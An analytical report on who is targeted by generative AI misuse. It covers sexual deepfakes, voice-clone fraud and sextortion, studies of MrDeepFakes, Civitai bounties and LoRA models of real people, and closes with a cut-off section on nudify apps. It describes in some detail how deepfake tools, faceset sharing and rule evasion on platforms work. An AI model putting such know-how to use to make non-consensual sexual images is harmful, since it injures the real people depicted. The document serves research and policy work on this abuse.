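# Market demand and the victims of generative AI misuse

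## Who is targeted, who pays, and how both are measured

Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of existing material to produce new text, pictures, video or speech. Some people use it to abuse others by making sexual images of real people without their consent, copying a relative's voice to ask for money over the phone, or fabricating scenes that humiliate public figures.

The victims differ by type of abuse. Sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images or videos of a real person made or shared without consent, mostly depict women. For fraud, the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the US bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, found that people aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the financial losses in AI-related cases. Sextortion is the threat to release someone's sexual images, which may be real or fake, and is usually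 called financial sextortion when the offender wants money. People in their twenties filed more complaints about sextortion than any other age group.

All of these offenders have access to inexpensive tools for making fakes, so the tools alone do not explain why they choose different victims. Demand might explain the difference, meaning who wants the product, who pays for it and what the offender gains. Testing this requires care because the available figures count different things, and a group that looks worst hit in one count can look lightly hit in another. In this section, "target" means anyone an offender depicts, calls, impersonates or harasses.

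### The tools

An image model is a program that has learned from many captioned pictures to produce a new picture from a written description or alter one the user supplies. Newer video models can animate a single photograph. Some models run only on their developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the user's account. Open-weight models are released as files containing the numbers learned in training (the "weights"), which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the anonymous message board 4chan, points out that once such files are public, no single body can monitor or prevent their misuse.

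General image models are not very good at depicting a particular named person. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts an image model, for example to depict one individual, without changing the model itself. People share LoRAs on public repositories such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Nudify apps are even easier to use. They are websites, apps or bots that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which maps the technologies behind sexual deepfakes, describes these apps as a multi-million-dollar economy open to people with no technical skill.

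A voice-cloning model takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new sentences in that voice. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fraud that uses a cloned voice often has two targets, the person whose voice the offender copies and the person who answers the phone.

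### Three sources of demand

Consumption demand comes from people who want the abusive material itself, whether or not they pay. A requester asks for a sexual deepfake, or for a tool to make one, and a provider makes it. The person in the picture takes no part in this exchange and may never learn that the picture exists. Because nobody needs her money or attention, the choice of target should follow the tastes of the audience. If the audience is mostly men attracted to women, the targets will be mostly women, rich or poor. A provider who wants many viewers will pick someone famous, while a requester with a private interest may pick a colleague. The picture does not have to convince anyone that it is real. Ding and Suresh (2025) note in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that many sexual deepfakes harm the target despite carrying a watermark or a label calling them fake, whereas the harm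 from voice cloning depends on whether the listener can detect it.

Extraction is misuse in which the offender's income comes from the victim, as in fraud and financial sextortion. These offenders should look for savings, for people who are easy to reach, and for fear or shame strong enough to make someone pay quickly. The victim's sex and looks should matter only as far as they predict payment. The large losses of older Americans fit this pattern. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, connects those losses with wealth, noting that baby boomers, now roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of the country's wealth, and millennials 11%. But sextortion can also pay when the victim is a frightened 20-year-old with a few hundred dollars, so extraction is compatible with both old and young victims. It explains who is targeted only when one also specifies how the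 offender gets paid.

Other offenders want to silence or punish someone, whether by causing her distress, damaging her standing or driving her out of public view. They are likely to target people with a public voice, such as politicians and journalists, or people they have a history with, such as former partners and classmates. Ding and colleagues describe victims retreating from online spaces for fear of harassment.

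Bengio and colleagues' table of harms from fake content matches part of this scheme. Its entries for scams and blackmail fall under extraction, and those for defamation and bullying fall under the wish to silence or punish. The table has no entry for consumption, but they discuss sexual deepfakes under a separate heading.

One image can serve several purposes. A man who posts a photograph of his former girlfriend and asks strangers for a nude version may want the picture, her humiliation, or both, and counting images won't distinguish these motives. What happens to the image afterwards is better evidence. Extraction requires sending the target a demand. Punishment usually requires that the target, or people she knows, see the image. Consumption requires neither, and the consumer has reason to keep the image secret.

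### Explanations from the supply side

Demand is one possible explanation for who is targeted, but there are others. Offenders can fake only what their source material, tools and hosts allow, and any of these limits might determine who becomes a target.

The supply of photographs can limit who is targeted. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a survey of models on public repositories, reports that a LoRA of a person can take as few as 20 images. Actors and singers have far more than that online, but many private people do not. This alone would have filled the early sites with celebrities even if requesters had preferred to target acquaintances, as Cui and colleagues argue. They add that a single photograph is now enough, so having more pictures online no longer makes celebrities easier to target. A shortage of photographs cannot readily explain the skew towards women, since male actors, athletes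 and politicians also have plenty of pictures online.

Technical difficulty also affects who chooses the targets. Older face-swap programs took considerable skill, so a small number of producers chose for everybody. Cui and colleagues cite nudify services that charge as little as $0.06 an image, and at that price the preferences of ordinary users start to influence who is targeted.

The difficulty of making an image can also depend on the subject's sex. Ding and colleagues recount that DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not generate images of men because its training set contained only images of women. Every image from such a tool would depict a woman even if half its users had wanted men. The developer probably chose that training set because the expected customers wanted women, so past demand is built into present tools, and a count of the images they produce cannot separate demand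 from the tools' limits. General-purpose models that can depict anyone provide a cleaner test of demand.

Platform rules also affect who is targeted. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025, allowed only celebrities as targets, so a count of its targets could not have shown whether its users wanted pictures of private people. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied has no such rule. Like the supply of photographs, a celebrities-only rule could help explain why targets are famous, but it doesn't explain the balance between women and men. Of the supply-side explanations, only the training data could directly explain that balance.

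### The targeting ratio

The share of women among targets means little until one knows the share of women among the people who could have been targets. Call the first share t and the second b. Women's rate of being targeted is then proportional to t/b, and everyone else's to (1 − t)/(1 − b). The targeting ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate for everyone else:

targeting ratio = (t/b) / ((1 − t)/(1 − b))

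A ratio of 1 means both groups face the same rate. If women are half of the population at risk, b is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to t/(1 − t). *Deepfakes on Demand* found that 96% of deepfake models target women, so t is 0.96 and the ratio is 0.96/0.04, or 24. For the sexual images that the chatbot Grok made on the social network X, t is 0.809 and the ratio is about 4.2. The first ratio is more than five times the second, although the percentages differ by only about 15 points.

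The formula is touchy near the top of the scale. An error of two points either way in the 96% figure would put the ratio anywhere between about 16 and 49. (Another 96% is in circulation and easy to confuse with this one: Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, which is not a statement about how many of them depict women.)

Choosing b, the share of women in the population at risk, is a bigger difficulty. Half is a fair value when anyone might be a target. When the targets are celebrities, b should be the share of women among celebrities, but there is no agreed list of celebrities. Cui and colleagues include actors, singers, politicians, athletes and any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. Excluding the influencers, or counting only the politicians, changes the share of women. The table gives the ratio for three assumed values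 of b. Its middle row uses the roughly nine-to-one balance of women to men that *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found among deepfake requests on Civitai.

| Women's share of targets | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (downloadable models) | 56 | 24 | 10 |
| 90% (requests on Civitai) | 21 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 80.9% (Grok images on X) | 9.9 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

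The top row would fall to 1 only if women were 96% of all celebrities. The conclusion that these models disproportionately target women therefore holds for any sensible choice of b, but the size of the effect depends on that choice, and 10 and 56 are both possible. The Grok row is less secure, since a b of 0.8 would bring it almost to 1. But *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that the targets on X included private individuals as well as public figures, and one half is a reasonable b for private individuals.

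The choice of b can also hide the preference a researcher is trying to measure. Suppose the researcher defines the population at risk as the celebrities whom users of these sites already follow. If the users mostly follow women, b will be high and the ratio will fall towards 1, because b already reflects their preference.

### Files, people, complaints and dollars

The three percentages in the table are based on different units, none of which is individual people. *Deepfakes on Demand* covers almost 35,000 model files, the Civitai figure covers requests, and the Grok study covers conversations, some of which involve two or more targets. The Grok study's gender figures describe how feminine or masculine a person appears in the output, which may differ from the person's actual gender.

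A count of files can differ greatly from a count of people. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 distinct celebrities on 4chan, and the ten most popular accounted for 15.7% of the celebrity files. That is an average of about 170 files for each of the ten and about three for each of the others. Counting downloads would probably increase the share of famous people further, since thousands of users can download the same file. Counting requests increases the share of private people, who outnumbered celebrities nearly three to one in requests on 4chan but made up only 55.8% of the targets when the researchers counted files.

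Extraction is usually measured by either the number of complaints or the money lost, and which group appears worst hit can depend on the measure. Among sextortion complaints to the FBI in 2025 that gave an age, people in their twenties filed 34% but accounted for 16% of the money lost, while people aged 60 and over filed about 10% and accounted for 34% of the money lost. The average loss per complaint was about $330 for people in their twenties and about $2,400 for people aged 60 and over.

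AI-related complaints of all kinds show the same reversal. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of 22,364 complaints (14%) but lost $352 million of $893 million (39%). If they make up roughly a quarter of the US population, their targeting ratio is about 0.5 by complaints, which makes them look half as exposed as everyone else, but about 2 by money lost. The true ratios are somewhat higher, because these count people who gave no age as under 60. People who gave no age filed 16% of complaints about cyber-enabled fraud in general, and the same share here would raise the complaint ratio only to about 0.6.

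Fraud not labeled as AI-related follows this pattern too. In *Protecting Older Consumers, 2024–2025*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that older adults reported losing money less often than younger adults, but their median losses were much higher. Dollar totals also mostly reflect a small share of victims. According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more that year and accounted for 70% of the money their age group reported losing.

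Financial loss is an even worse measure of harm when the offender doesn't ask for money. The FBI received 763 complaints of AI-related harassment or stalking, with losses of $1.4 million. These made up 3.4% of all AI-related complaints but less than 0.2% of the losses. Ranking harms by dollars lost therefore leaves out nearly all harassment, as well as sexual deepfakes when the offender doesn't demand payment.

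### What each kind of source misses

Researchers can observe requesters and providers directly on public forums, but they miss what happens elsewhere, including images that someone makes with a nudify app and keeps on a phone. Cui and colleagues found many links from 4chan to file-hosting services and to private groups on Discord and Telegram. Deepfakes of one celebrity appeared in 38 threads, while those of private people rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared, so a researcher who samples popular sites will see the celebrity far more often than any one private person.

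Complaint data covers people who know something has happened to them and report it to the authorities, and the same person may file twice. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related only if it mentions AI. In 2025, victims lost $632 million to investment scams marked this way, out of more than $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. The bureau takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some surely do not, but part of the gap must be scams that used no AI, and complaints cannot show how large that part is.

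Reported losses leave out victims who never come forward. Older Americans reported $3 billion in fraud losses to the FTC for 2025, but Novak gives the agency's estimate of the real figure as $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on the method. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable if some groups report more readily than others. The FTC suspects that older adults may be more likely to report fraud attempts in which they lost no money, which would make them look better at avoiding losses than they are.

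Surveys reach people who never complain to anyone, but their samples contain few victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made sexual deepfakes of them. That is about 350 people, or 35 per country on average, before any split by sex or age. Surveys also miss targets who don't know they have been targeted. This matters most for consumption demand, where the requester has no reason to tell the target, and least for extraction, where the offender has to contact the target to get paid.

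Incident databases collect cases largely from news reports. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of the evidence on harm from fake content comes from these databases, and little comes from systematic measurement. The number of recorded incidents has climbed since 2021, which may reflect more abuse, more journalists covering the subject, or both. The databases mostly leave out cases that the press didn't cover. Cui and colleagues observe that celebrities attract coverage and have the means to respond, while private people have fewer ways to be heard and may prefer that nobody learns what happened.

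## MrDeepFakes: a paid market in celebrity deepfakes

MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities only, opened in February 2018 and shut down in May 2025 after losing a service provider and data, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. By then it had more than 650,000 users and over two billion views (Patriquin, 2025, *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*). Most of the women in its videos had no connection with the people who made or watched the videos, so the site is a fairly clear case of consumption demand.

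The most detailed study of MrDeepFakes is *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, by Han, Li and colleagues (2024). They collected the site's public text in October and November 2023, including video titles, the names of the people depicted, view counts and forum posts, but downloaded no videos. Their figures therefore describe the site about 18 months before it closed, and exclude private messages and non-English discussion.

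The site had a video section, where visitors could watch sexual deepfakes for free, and a forum, where members swapped technical advice and requesters asked for custom videos, sometimes offering to pay.

### Origins on Reddit

The community started in December 2017 on r/deepfakes, a discussion board on Reddit. Even then, its targets included people other than film stars. Vice spoke to a minor YouTube celebrity who learned of a deepfake of herself because her middle-school-aged audience had stumbled on it. Reddit banned the board in February 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened eight days later.

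Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, compared archived posts from the Reddit board with the MrDeepFakes forum up to August 2021. Discussion never recovered from the ban. From the start of 2020, MrDeepFakes averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the Reddit board's busiest month. But paid requests increased. The Reddit archive contains only 14 in two months, while the paid section of MrDeepFakes had 70 threads in August 2021 alone. Timmerman and colleagues partly attribute this increase to the site's structure, which gave paid requests their own section.

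A tenfold rise is probably too high. Timmerman and colleagues counted 448 threads in the main paid section by August 2021, and Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests by November 2023. Unless users deleted many threads, only about 15 were added each month between those counts, double the Reddit rate. The Reddit archive also lacks any thread that disappeared before archiving. Still, the forum was much smaller, and payment had become a much bigger part of it.

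### The people in the videos

In November 2023 the site held about 43,000 videos from 1,880 uploaders, and the videos had more than 1.5 billion views in total. More than 90% of the videos named the person depicted, and Han and colleagues used these names to list 3,803 people. They then used search engines, news stories and social media profiles to look up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, who accounted for 95% of videos.

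Of these 1,942 people, 95.3% were women. Just over a third were American and 11% were Korean, many of them pop singers. Actors made up 58% and musicians 30%, with some people counted as both. Only 43 were political figures.

This 95.3% is a share of people, while the shares in the previous section are of files and requests. If women are half of the population at risk, the targeting ratio is about 20. The ratio would be about 47 if women were 30% of celebrities, and about 9 if they were 70%. The share is slightly lower when measured by videos, 91% of which depict women or LGBTQIA+ people. Some of that difference may come from videos that name nobody.

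A shortage of pictures of men does not seem to explain why so few of the forum's targets were men. For a good face-swap video, forum moderators recommended 3,000 to 15,000 images of the target's face from many angles, and members shared ready-made collections called facesets. Timmerman and colleagues found facesets for 455 people on the forum, 31% of them men. If the supply of facesets had determined who was targeted, men would have made up nearly a third of the targets, but they made up less than 5%. The comparison is rough, because the faceset count is two years older than the video count and some members made non-sexual videos. But men's facesets also drew less interest, with threads offering them averaging 614 views, compared with 1,361 for women's.

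Facesets help explain why the targets were famous and why some of them appeared so often. The ten most targeted people appeared in 400 to 900 videos each, together between 9% and 21% of all videos on the site. More than 40% of targets, roughly 1,500 people, appeared in just one video each, and they account for less than 4% of all videos.

Popularity alone could produce a long tail, but members' sharing of facesets probably lengthened it. Once someone had assembled thousands of images of an actress, every later video of her took less work. Starting on a new person was much harder. Han and colleagues found 326 threads asking for a new faceset, and only 8% received a reply with a link to a file-sharing site. So a count of videos overstates how strongly the audience preferred the top ten to everyone else.

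### Who paid, and for what

Most consumers paid nothing. Free views totaled 1.5 billion, while the forum had 830 public requests that offered payment and 411 that did not. Requests that offered payment got a first reply sooner, after a median of 16 hours compared with five days for free requests. More than 90% of the 707 requesters posted only once, although some may have gone back to the same provider privately.

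Han and colleagues searched the paid threads for currency symbols and, after removing spam and irrelevant posts, found only 58 that quoted a price. The average price was $87.50. About a third of the prices were $100 or more, and an eighth were $200 or more. The cheapest offer was $1 for a one-minute video, ready in half an hour. The offer excluded videos showing oral sex, which is difficult to fake because part of the face is covered.

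The top of the range, $1,500, was the fee a moderator suggested for hiring a professional effects artist to create a scene that he thought AI could not produce. If the average includes that figure, the other prices average about $63.

Requesters offered more for difficult camera angles and for two or more targets in one video. They also offered more for male targets, since facesets of men and suitable bodies to put them on were scarcer. Each of these offers came from about one request in the coded sample, so they show what could affect a price but not by how much. A video's length correlated only weakly with its price (0.29). Requesters who brought their own faceset could pay less. Moderators told requesters to distrust anything under about $50, but at least one of those moderators was selling videos himself.

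If all 830 paid requests had ended in a sale at the average price, providers would together have earned only about $73,000 in nearly six years. Private deals must have added to that, perhaps a great deal. Providers could also sell downloads for $2 to $32 and take donations in Bitcoin. A quarter of video descriptions gave contact details or invited private messages, so the free videos also advertised paid work. Han and colleagues found 292 Bitcoin addresses on the site, a fifth of which had received at least $1,000, but they could not tell which payments were for deepfakes.

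### What requesters said they wanted

To study motives, Han and colleagues had two researchers independently label a random sample of 263 of the 830 paid requests. They report three motives: sexual gratification, power over the target, and contributing to the community.

The evidence for the three motives is uneven. Requesters mentioned their own sexual pleasure in 23.7% of the sample. In 7.1%, they said other members would enjoy the video, typically because nobody had made one of the woman yet and it would be popular. Only two requests (0.8%) fit the label for proving one's masculinity, and Han and colleagues describe the evidence on power as anecdotal. One requester wanted a video of a woman partly because she had a big ego and it might humble her. Another offered a bonus if the provider made the scene painful. At least two-thirds of the requests gave none of these reasons, possibly because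 people ordering pornography on a pornography site see no need to explain why they want it.

No request in the sample mentioned revenge, blackmail or damage to the target's reputation. This is consistent with nearly all of the demand being for consumption, but it is weak evidence, because someone planning blackmail has good reason not to say so on a public forum. The fame of the targets is better evidence, because a stranger has little hope of blackmailing a film star with a video labelled as a deepfake on a site full of similar ones.

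Han and colleagues also see a new kind of motive in requesters who called the videos art and the providers artists. This is weak evidence of motive, because requesters were trying to persuade skilled strangers to take on a job, sometimes for less than the usual price, and so had a reason to flatter them. Timmerman and colleagues found that members also made the claim about art when defending the creation of deepfakes without consent.

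### The celebrity-only rule

The site's rules allowed deepfakes only of celebrities. To count as one, a person who was famous through social media needed more than 200,000 followers on TikTok, or more than 100,000 on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch.

Moderators enforced this rule loosely. Of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues checked, 271 (14%) fell far below the thresholds. The researchers found no online presence for 29 of them. The share across the whole site may be higher, because the researchers did not check the less frequently depicted half of the list, which is more likely to include obscure people. It may also be lower, because some women may have deleted their accounts after discovering the videos.

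Another problem with the 14% is that follower counts are a poor measure of fame for people who became known some other way. The largest group Han and colleagues single out is 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no social media following, who appeared in more than 300 videos. A television newscaster may be familiar to much of her country without having many followers. She is still much less famous than a Hollywood actress and has less money for lawyers, but she is not a private person in the way a classmate is.

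Some requests on the forum targeted private people. About 11% of the sampled requests left out the target's name, against the rules, and eight of them said the target was not a celebrity. One requester wanted a video of a girl he liked, and another wanted one of his partner. Verified providers, who had a badge of trust from the site, answered both requests, and moderators left the threads up. The man who asked for a video of his partner later thanked the provider for finishing it within a week from just a few photographs.

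Even if all of the unnamed targets were private people, they would make up only about a ninth of requests. Private people later made up most of the requests on 4chan, which had no such rule. The rule probably explains part of this difference, even though it was poorly enforced. Anyone who read it had reason to ask elsewhere or by private message, and a provider could deliver the finished video without uploading it to the site.

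### Audience demand and uploaders' tastes

Two users posted all of the videos of the Guatemalan newscasters, and both described themselves as specialists in Latin American targets. Without them, most of the 38 women would probably never have appeared on the site. The 300 videos therefore do not show that there was a large audience for Guatemalan newscasters. The two users may simply have liked these women, or they may have picked a niche where they had no competitors. View counts would help to show how large the audience was, but Han and colleagues do not give them.

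Across the whole site, 657 users posted more than 95% of the videos, and what they made did not closely match what people watched. The Korean category had 7,600 videos and 137.5 million views, or about 18,000 views per video. The Indian and Bollywood category had 2,900 videos and 291.4 million views, or about 100,000 per video. A few hits cannot explain the gap, since the median Indian video also had nearly four times the views of the median Korean one. Older videos have had longer to collect views, and paying requesters may have wanted different people from those the free audience watched, but uploaders who cared only about views would surely have made more Indian videos and fewer Korean ones.

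Some providers said they followed demand. One told the forum that he made pornography because people wanted it, that he did not find it very arousing himself, and that he was there to learn the technology. When a requester asked for someone who specialised in stars of the 1970s and 1980s, another provider replied that he might do it if the requester suggested a celebrity who inspired him.

A few uploaders can therefore decide which women become targets, especially among the less famous, but their tastes explain much less well why nearly all of the targets are women. Two people added 38 newscasters, but for 95% of the targets to be women, most of the several hundred main uploaders must have chosen to target women. The faceset threads suggest that the forum's readers shared this preference.

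## Civitai: paid requests and models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Most requesters who offered a reward there wanted a tool for making pictures themselves, whereas customers of MrDeepFakes paid for finished videos. Civitai is also much larger, with about 3 million registered users by November 2024, and most of its models have nothing to do with real people. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, catalogued 221,304 add-on files on the site and found that 15% were meant to reproduce a particular person. Anime is a more common subject, tagged on 32% of models.

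Because a LoRA can depict a man as easily as a woman, the choice of targets on Civitai is fairly good evidence of demand.

### How bounties work

Civitai introduced paid requests, which it calls bounties, in late 2023. A requester describes what they want, usually with example images, and offers a reward in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per 1,000. Providers compete by submitting entries, and the requester awards the Buzz to one or more of them.

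Soon after the launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the bounties were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant online presence. An Instagram influencer who learned she was the subject of a bounty told the outlet that people had misused her image for years, but this had never crossed her mind.

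*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Requesters had awarded the reward for 84% of them by the time the researchers collected the data. About 61% of the bounties asked for a LoRA and 30% for images.

### Why a LoRA matters more than an image

A provider who delivers a LoRA instead of a single image enables anyone with a copy of the file to make any number of images of the same person, in poses and settings the requester never mentioned. Training a LoRA can take as little as 15 minutes on a good home computer, according to tutorials cited in *Deepfakes on Demand*.

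Requesting a LoRA is also separate from using it. Someone can ask for a LoRA of an actress, supply only ordinary photographs of her, and later use the file on their own computer to make pornography. Neither Civitai nor the provider would see the result.

Civitai also cannot recall copies of a file it has removed. *It Takes a Forum* (Butler, 2026) counted 156 LoRA files of 141 female celebrities that 4chan users shared or discussed between June and November 2025. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed eight repositories for models that break their host's rules, and found 997 that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through an archive site. Probably few of the 997 depict real people, since such models were only 4% of everything the survey found, but a LoRA of a real person can survive removal in the same way.

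### The 323 requests for real people

Of the 4,847 bounties, 323 (6.7%) targeted a real person. The targets were women in 290 cases, men in 32 and a non-binary person in one. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers and adult performers. In four cases, the requester claimed to be the target or the target's spouse. One did so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request, and nobody on the site could check the claim.

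Only 24 of the 323 (7%) were explicit, 23 of them for women, compared with 48% of all bounties on the site. The method probably missed some. The researchers treated a bounty as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its example images R or higher. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for real people in both the text and the images of the non-explicit bounties. For the explicit ones they used only titles and descriptions, because GPT-4.1 would not process the most explicit images. This would have missed a bounty that showed a recognisable actress without naming her. A human reviewer checked every case that GPT-4.1 flagged, so 24 is a reliable minimum.

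Requesters also had a reason to hide what they wanted, because Civitai prohibited explicit depictions of real people and they could request a LoRA without mentioning sexual content. Some of the other 299 requests were surely for LoRAs intended for pornography, and some surely were not. The bounties cannot show how many of each there were, so counting all 323 as requests for sexual deepfakes would be wrong.

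### Small rewards

The average reward was $6.00 for explicit bounties and $5.30 for the rest. These averages cover every subject, including anime characters and clothing. If bounties for real people offered about the same, all 323 were worth around $1,700, enough to buy about 20 videos at the average price on MrDeepFakes.

Providers who uploaded models without a bounty earned even less from the site. Users could tip them in Buzz, and tips for models of real people totaled nearly 1.5 million Buzz, or $1,500. That averages about four cents for each of the 34,439 models that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted.

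Some developers make money elsewhere. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models to one operation that took orders through an online form and listed 914 completed commissions. But it mainly made pornographic models and models of copyrighted characters, and there is no comparable figure for models of real people. Status may matter more than money to many developers. Civitai ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, which Wagner and Cetinic criticise for encouraging people to make such models. Others may have made models of women they liked and shared them, as some uploaders on MrDeepFakes seem to have done with videos.

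### How concentrated the demand was

If a few people post most of the requests, a site can remove much of the demand by banning them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* measures this with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If there are n requesters and requester i has posted xᵢ bounties, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

G is the average gap between two requesters' bounty counts, divided by twice the average number of bounties per requester. It is 0 when everyone posts the same number and approaches 1 when one person posts nearly everything. Suppose four requesters post one bounty each and a fifth posts six. The gaps add up to 40, because the fifth requester differs by 5 from each of the other four and the formula counts every pair twice. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, so G is 0.4. In this example, the busiest 20% of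 requesters posted 60% of the bounties.

The actual figures are similar. Each bounty for a real person appears in the first row of the table and again in one of the other two rows, depending on whether the bounty was explicit.

| Type of bounty | Share posted by the busiest 20% of requesters | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 56% | 0.45 |
| All non-explicit | 53% | 0.41 |
| All explicit | 49% | 0.37 |

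Demand for models of real people was the most concentrated of the three, but only slightly. The gap of three percentage points between the first two rows amounts to about ten of the 323 bounties, which one or two busy requesters could account for. Even if Civitai had banned the busiest fifth of requesters, the others would still have posted about 140 bounties for models of real people.

Supply was more concentrated than demand. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that 2,804 users had uploaded models of real people. Half of them uploaded only one, while a single user uploaded 975. The Gini coefficient would be 0.47 if everyone in between had uploaded the same number, and higher if they had not. Banning the most active uploaders would therefore remove a larger share of uploads than banning the most active requesters would remove of requests.

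### Models, downloads and victims

*Deepfakes on Demand* counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The finding that 96% of models target women comes from a different set of 2,083 models, which the researchers labelled by hand. These came from Civitai and Hugging Face and belonged to two popular families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux.

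The researchers left rarely downloaded models out of that set, so it is not a random sample of the 34,439. But the larger collection shows the same pattern. Of its 100 most downloaded models, 97 depict a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Uploaders tagged 6,883 models "female" and 99 "male".

Civitai users could choose freely among the uploaded models, and their downloads were even more skewed towards women than the uploads were. Within the hand-labelled set, models of women received 98.4% of downloads. If women are half of the population at risk, the targeting ratio is about 60 by downloads, compared with 24 by number of models.

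Bounties were less skewed toward women, possibly because people post them for models they cannot already find, and Civitai had many free models of famous women.

The download total doesn't show how many images people made. Someone who downloads a LoRA may make thousands of pictures with it or never use it, and may keep those pictures private. The total also shows little about how many people are affected, because the 100 most downloaded models, 0.3% of the models, account for almost 10% of downloads, and several models may depict the same woman. A private person may suffer more from a single download of her LoRA by a colleague than an actress does from 10,000 downloads of hers.

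It is also unclear how many of the models are used to make sexual deepfakes. About 15% were tagged "sexy", but only 77 models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit a model that could make them, if its example images were not suggestive. One uploader wrote that a model of an adult performer had been trained on explicit pictures and would tend to produce more of them.

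### Who the targets were

To find out who the models depict, Wagner and Cetinic gave the names and tags of 33,804 files to three language models and asked for each target's identity, sex, country and profession. They kept a result only if at least two of the three outputs matched on name and country and all three matched on sex. Merging files of the same person left 8,243 people.

Actors were the largest group among both women and men. Adult performers came second among women, and public figures second among men. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where many of the targets were voice actors.

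This method cannot find people whom language models do not recognise, so it misses private people and most minor influencers. *Deepfakes on Demand* gives some idea of who is missing. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of their targets had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of online content creators for which the developers said they had taken the training pictures from the creators' own social media accounts.

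The preference for women on Civitai extends beyond real people. Wagner and Cetinic used a program that estimates age and sex to analyze about 40,000 images sampled from the site, and found 6.2 female figures for every male one. Women were thus about 86% of the figures, close to their 90% share of bounty targets. Much of the imbalance among targets may therefore come from the audience's general preference for looking at women, real or not. Among models tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man".

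Wagner and Cetinic also trace some of the sexual content to anime subculture. Training a LoRA requires a caption for each picture, and most people use a program to write the captions. Many of these programs use vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 popular models. More than 70% of these had captions in Danbooru's style, as did 43% of the models of real people.

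This is good evidence that tools from one subculture have spread through the whole site, but weaker evidence about what their users want. Danbooru's vocabulary also includes harmless tags such as "red dress", and someone training a LoRA of a politician might use the program only because it came with the software.

### Rules on real people and their enforcement

Until 2025, Civitai allowed requests for real people as long as the images were not explicit. In May 2025 it banned all models of real people under pressure from payment processors and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported.

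A notice that Civitai displayed on certain bounties gives some evidence of how well it enforced the earlier rule. The notice stated that the site allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use of a real person's likeness, and it gave that person a way to request removal. It did not remove the bounty, but it indicates which bounties Civitai had identified as involving a real person. The site could hardly apply its rule to those it had missed.

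*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* reports that the notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit bounties for real people but only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. With so few explicit bounties, the underlying rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, but even 75% is below the rate for non-explicit bounties. Civitai has not explained how it chose which bounties got the notice. If it relied partly on requesters to declare that the target was real, those asking for explicit images had the most reason to withhold that information.

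Civitai still allowed free models of real people when Flux, which is easier to adapt than earlier open-weight models, came out in August 2024. Uploads of celebrity models then jumped. In December 2024, users added almost 2,400 of them, about seven times the number of bounties for real people in the entire study. By then, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on the site depicted a real person. The researchers who studied the bounties still found both explicit and non-explicit deepfakes on the site after the 2025 ban.

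## Nudify apps and their use in schools

A nudify app needs only one photograph of the target and returns a nude version within seconds or minutes, so anyone with a photograph online can become a target. By comparison, a face-swap video on MrDeepFakes could need thousands of pictures, and a LoRA needs about 20.

### What the sites sell

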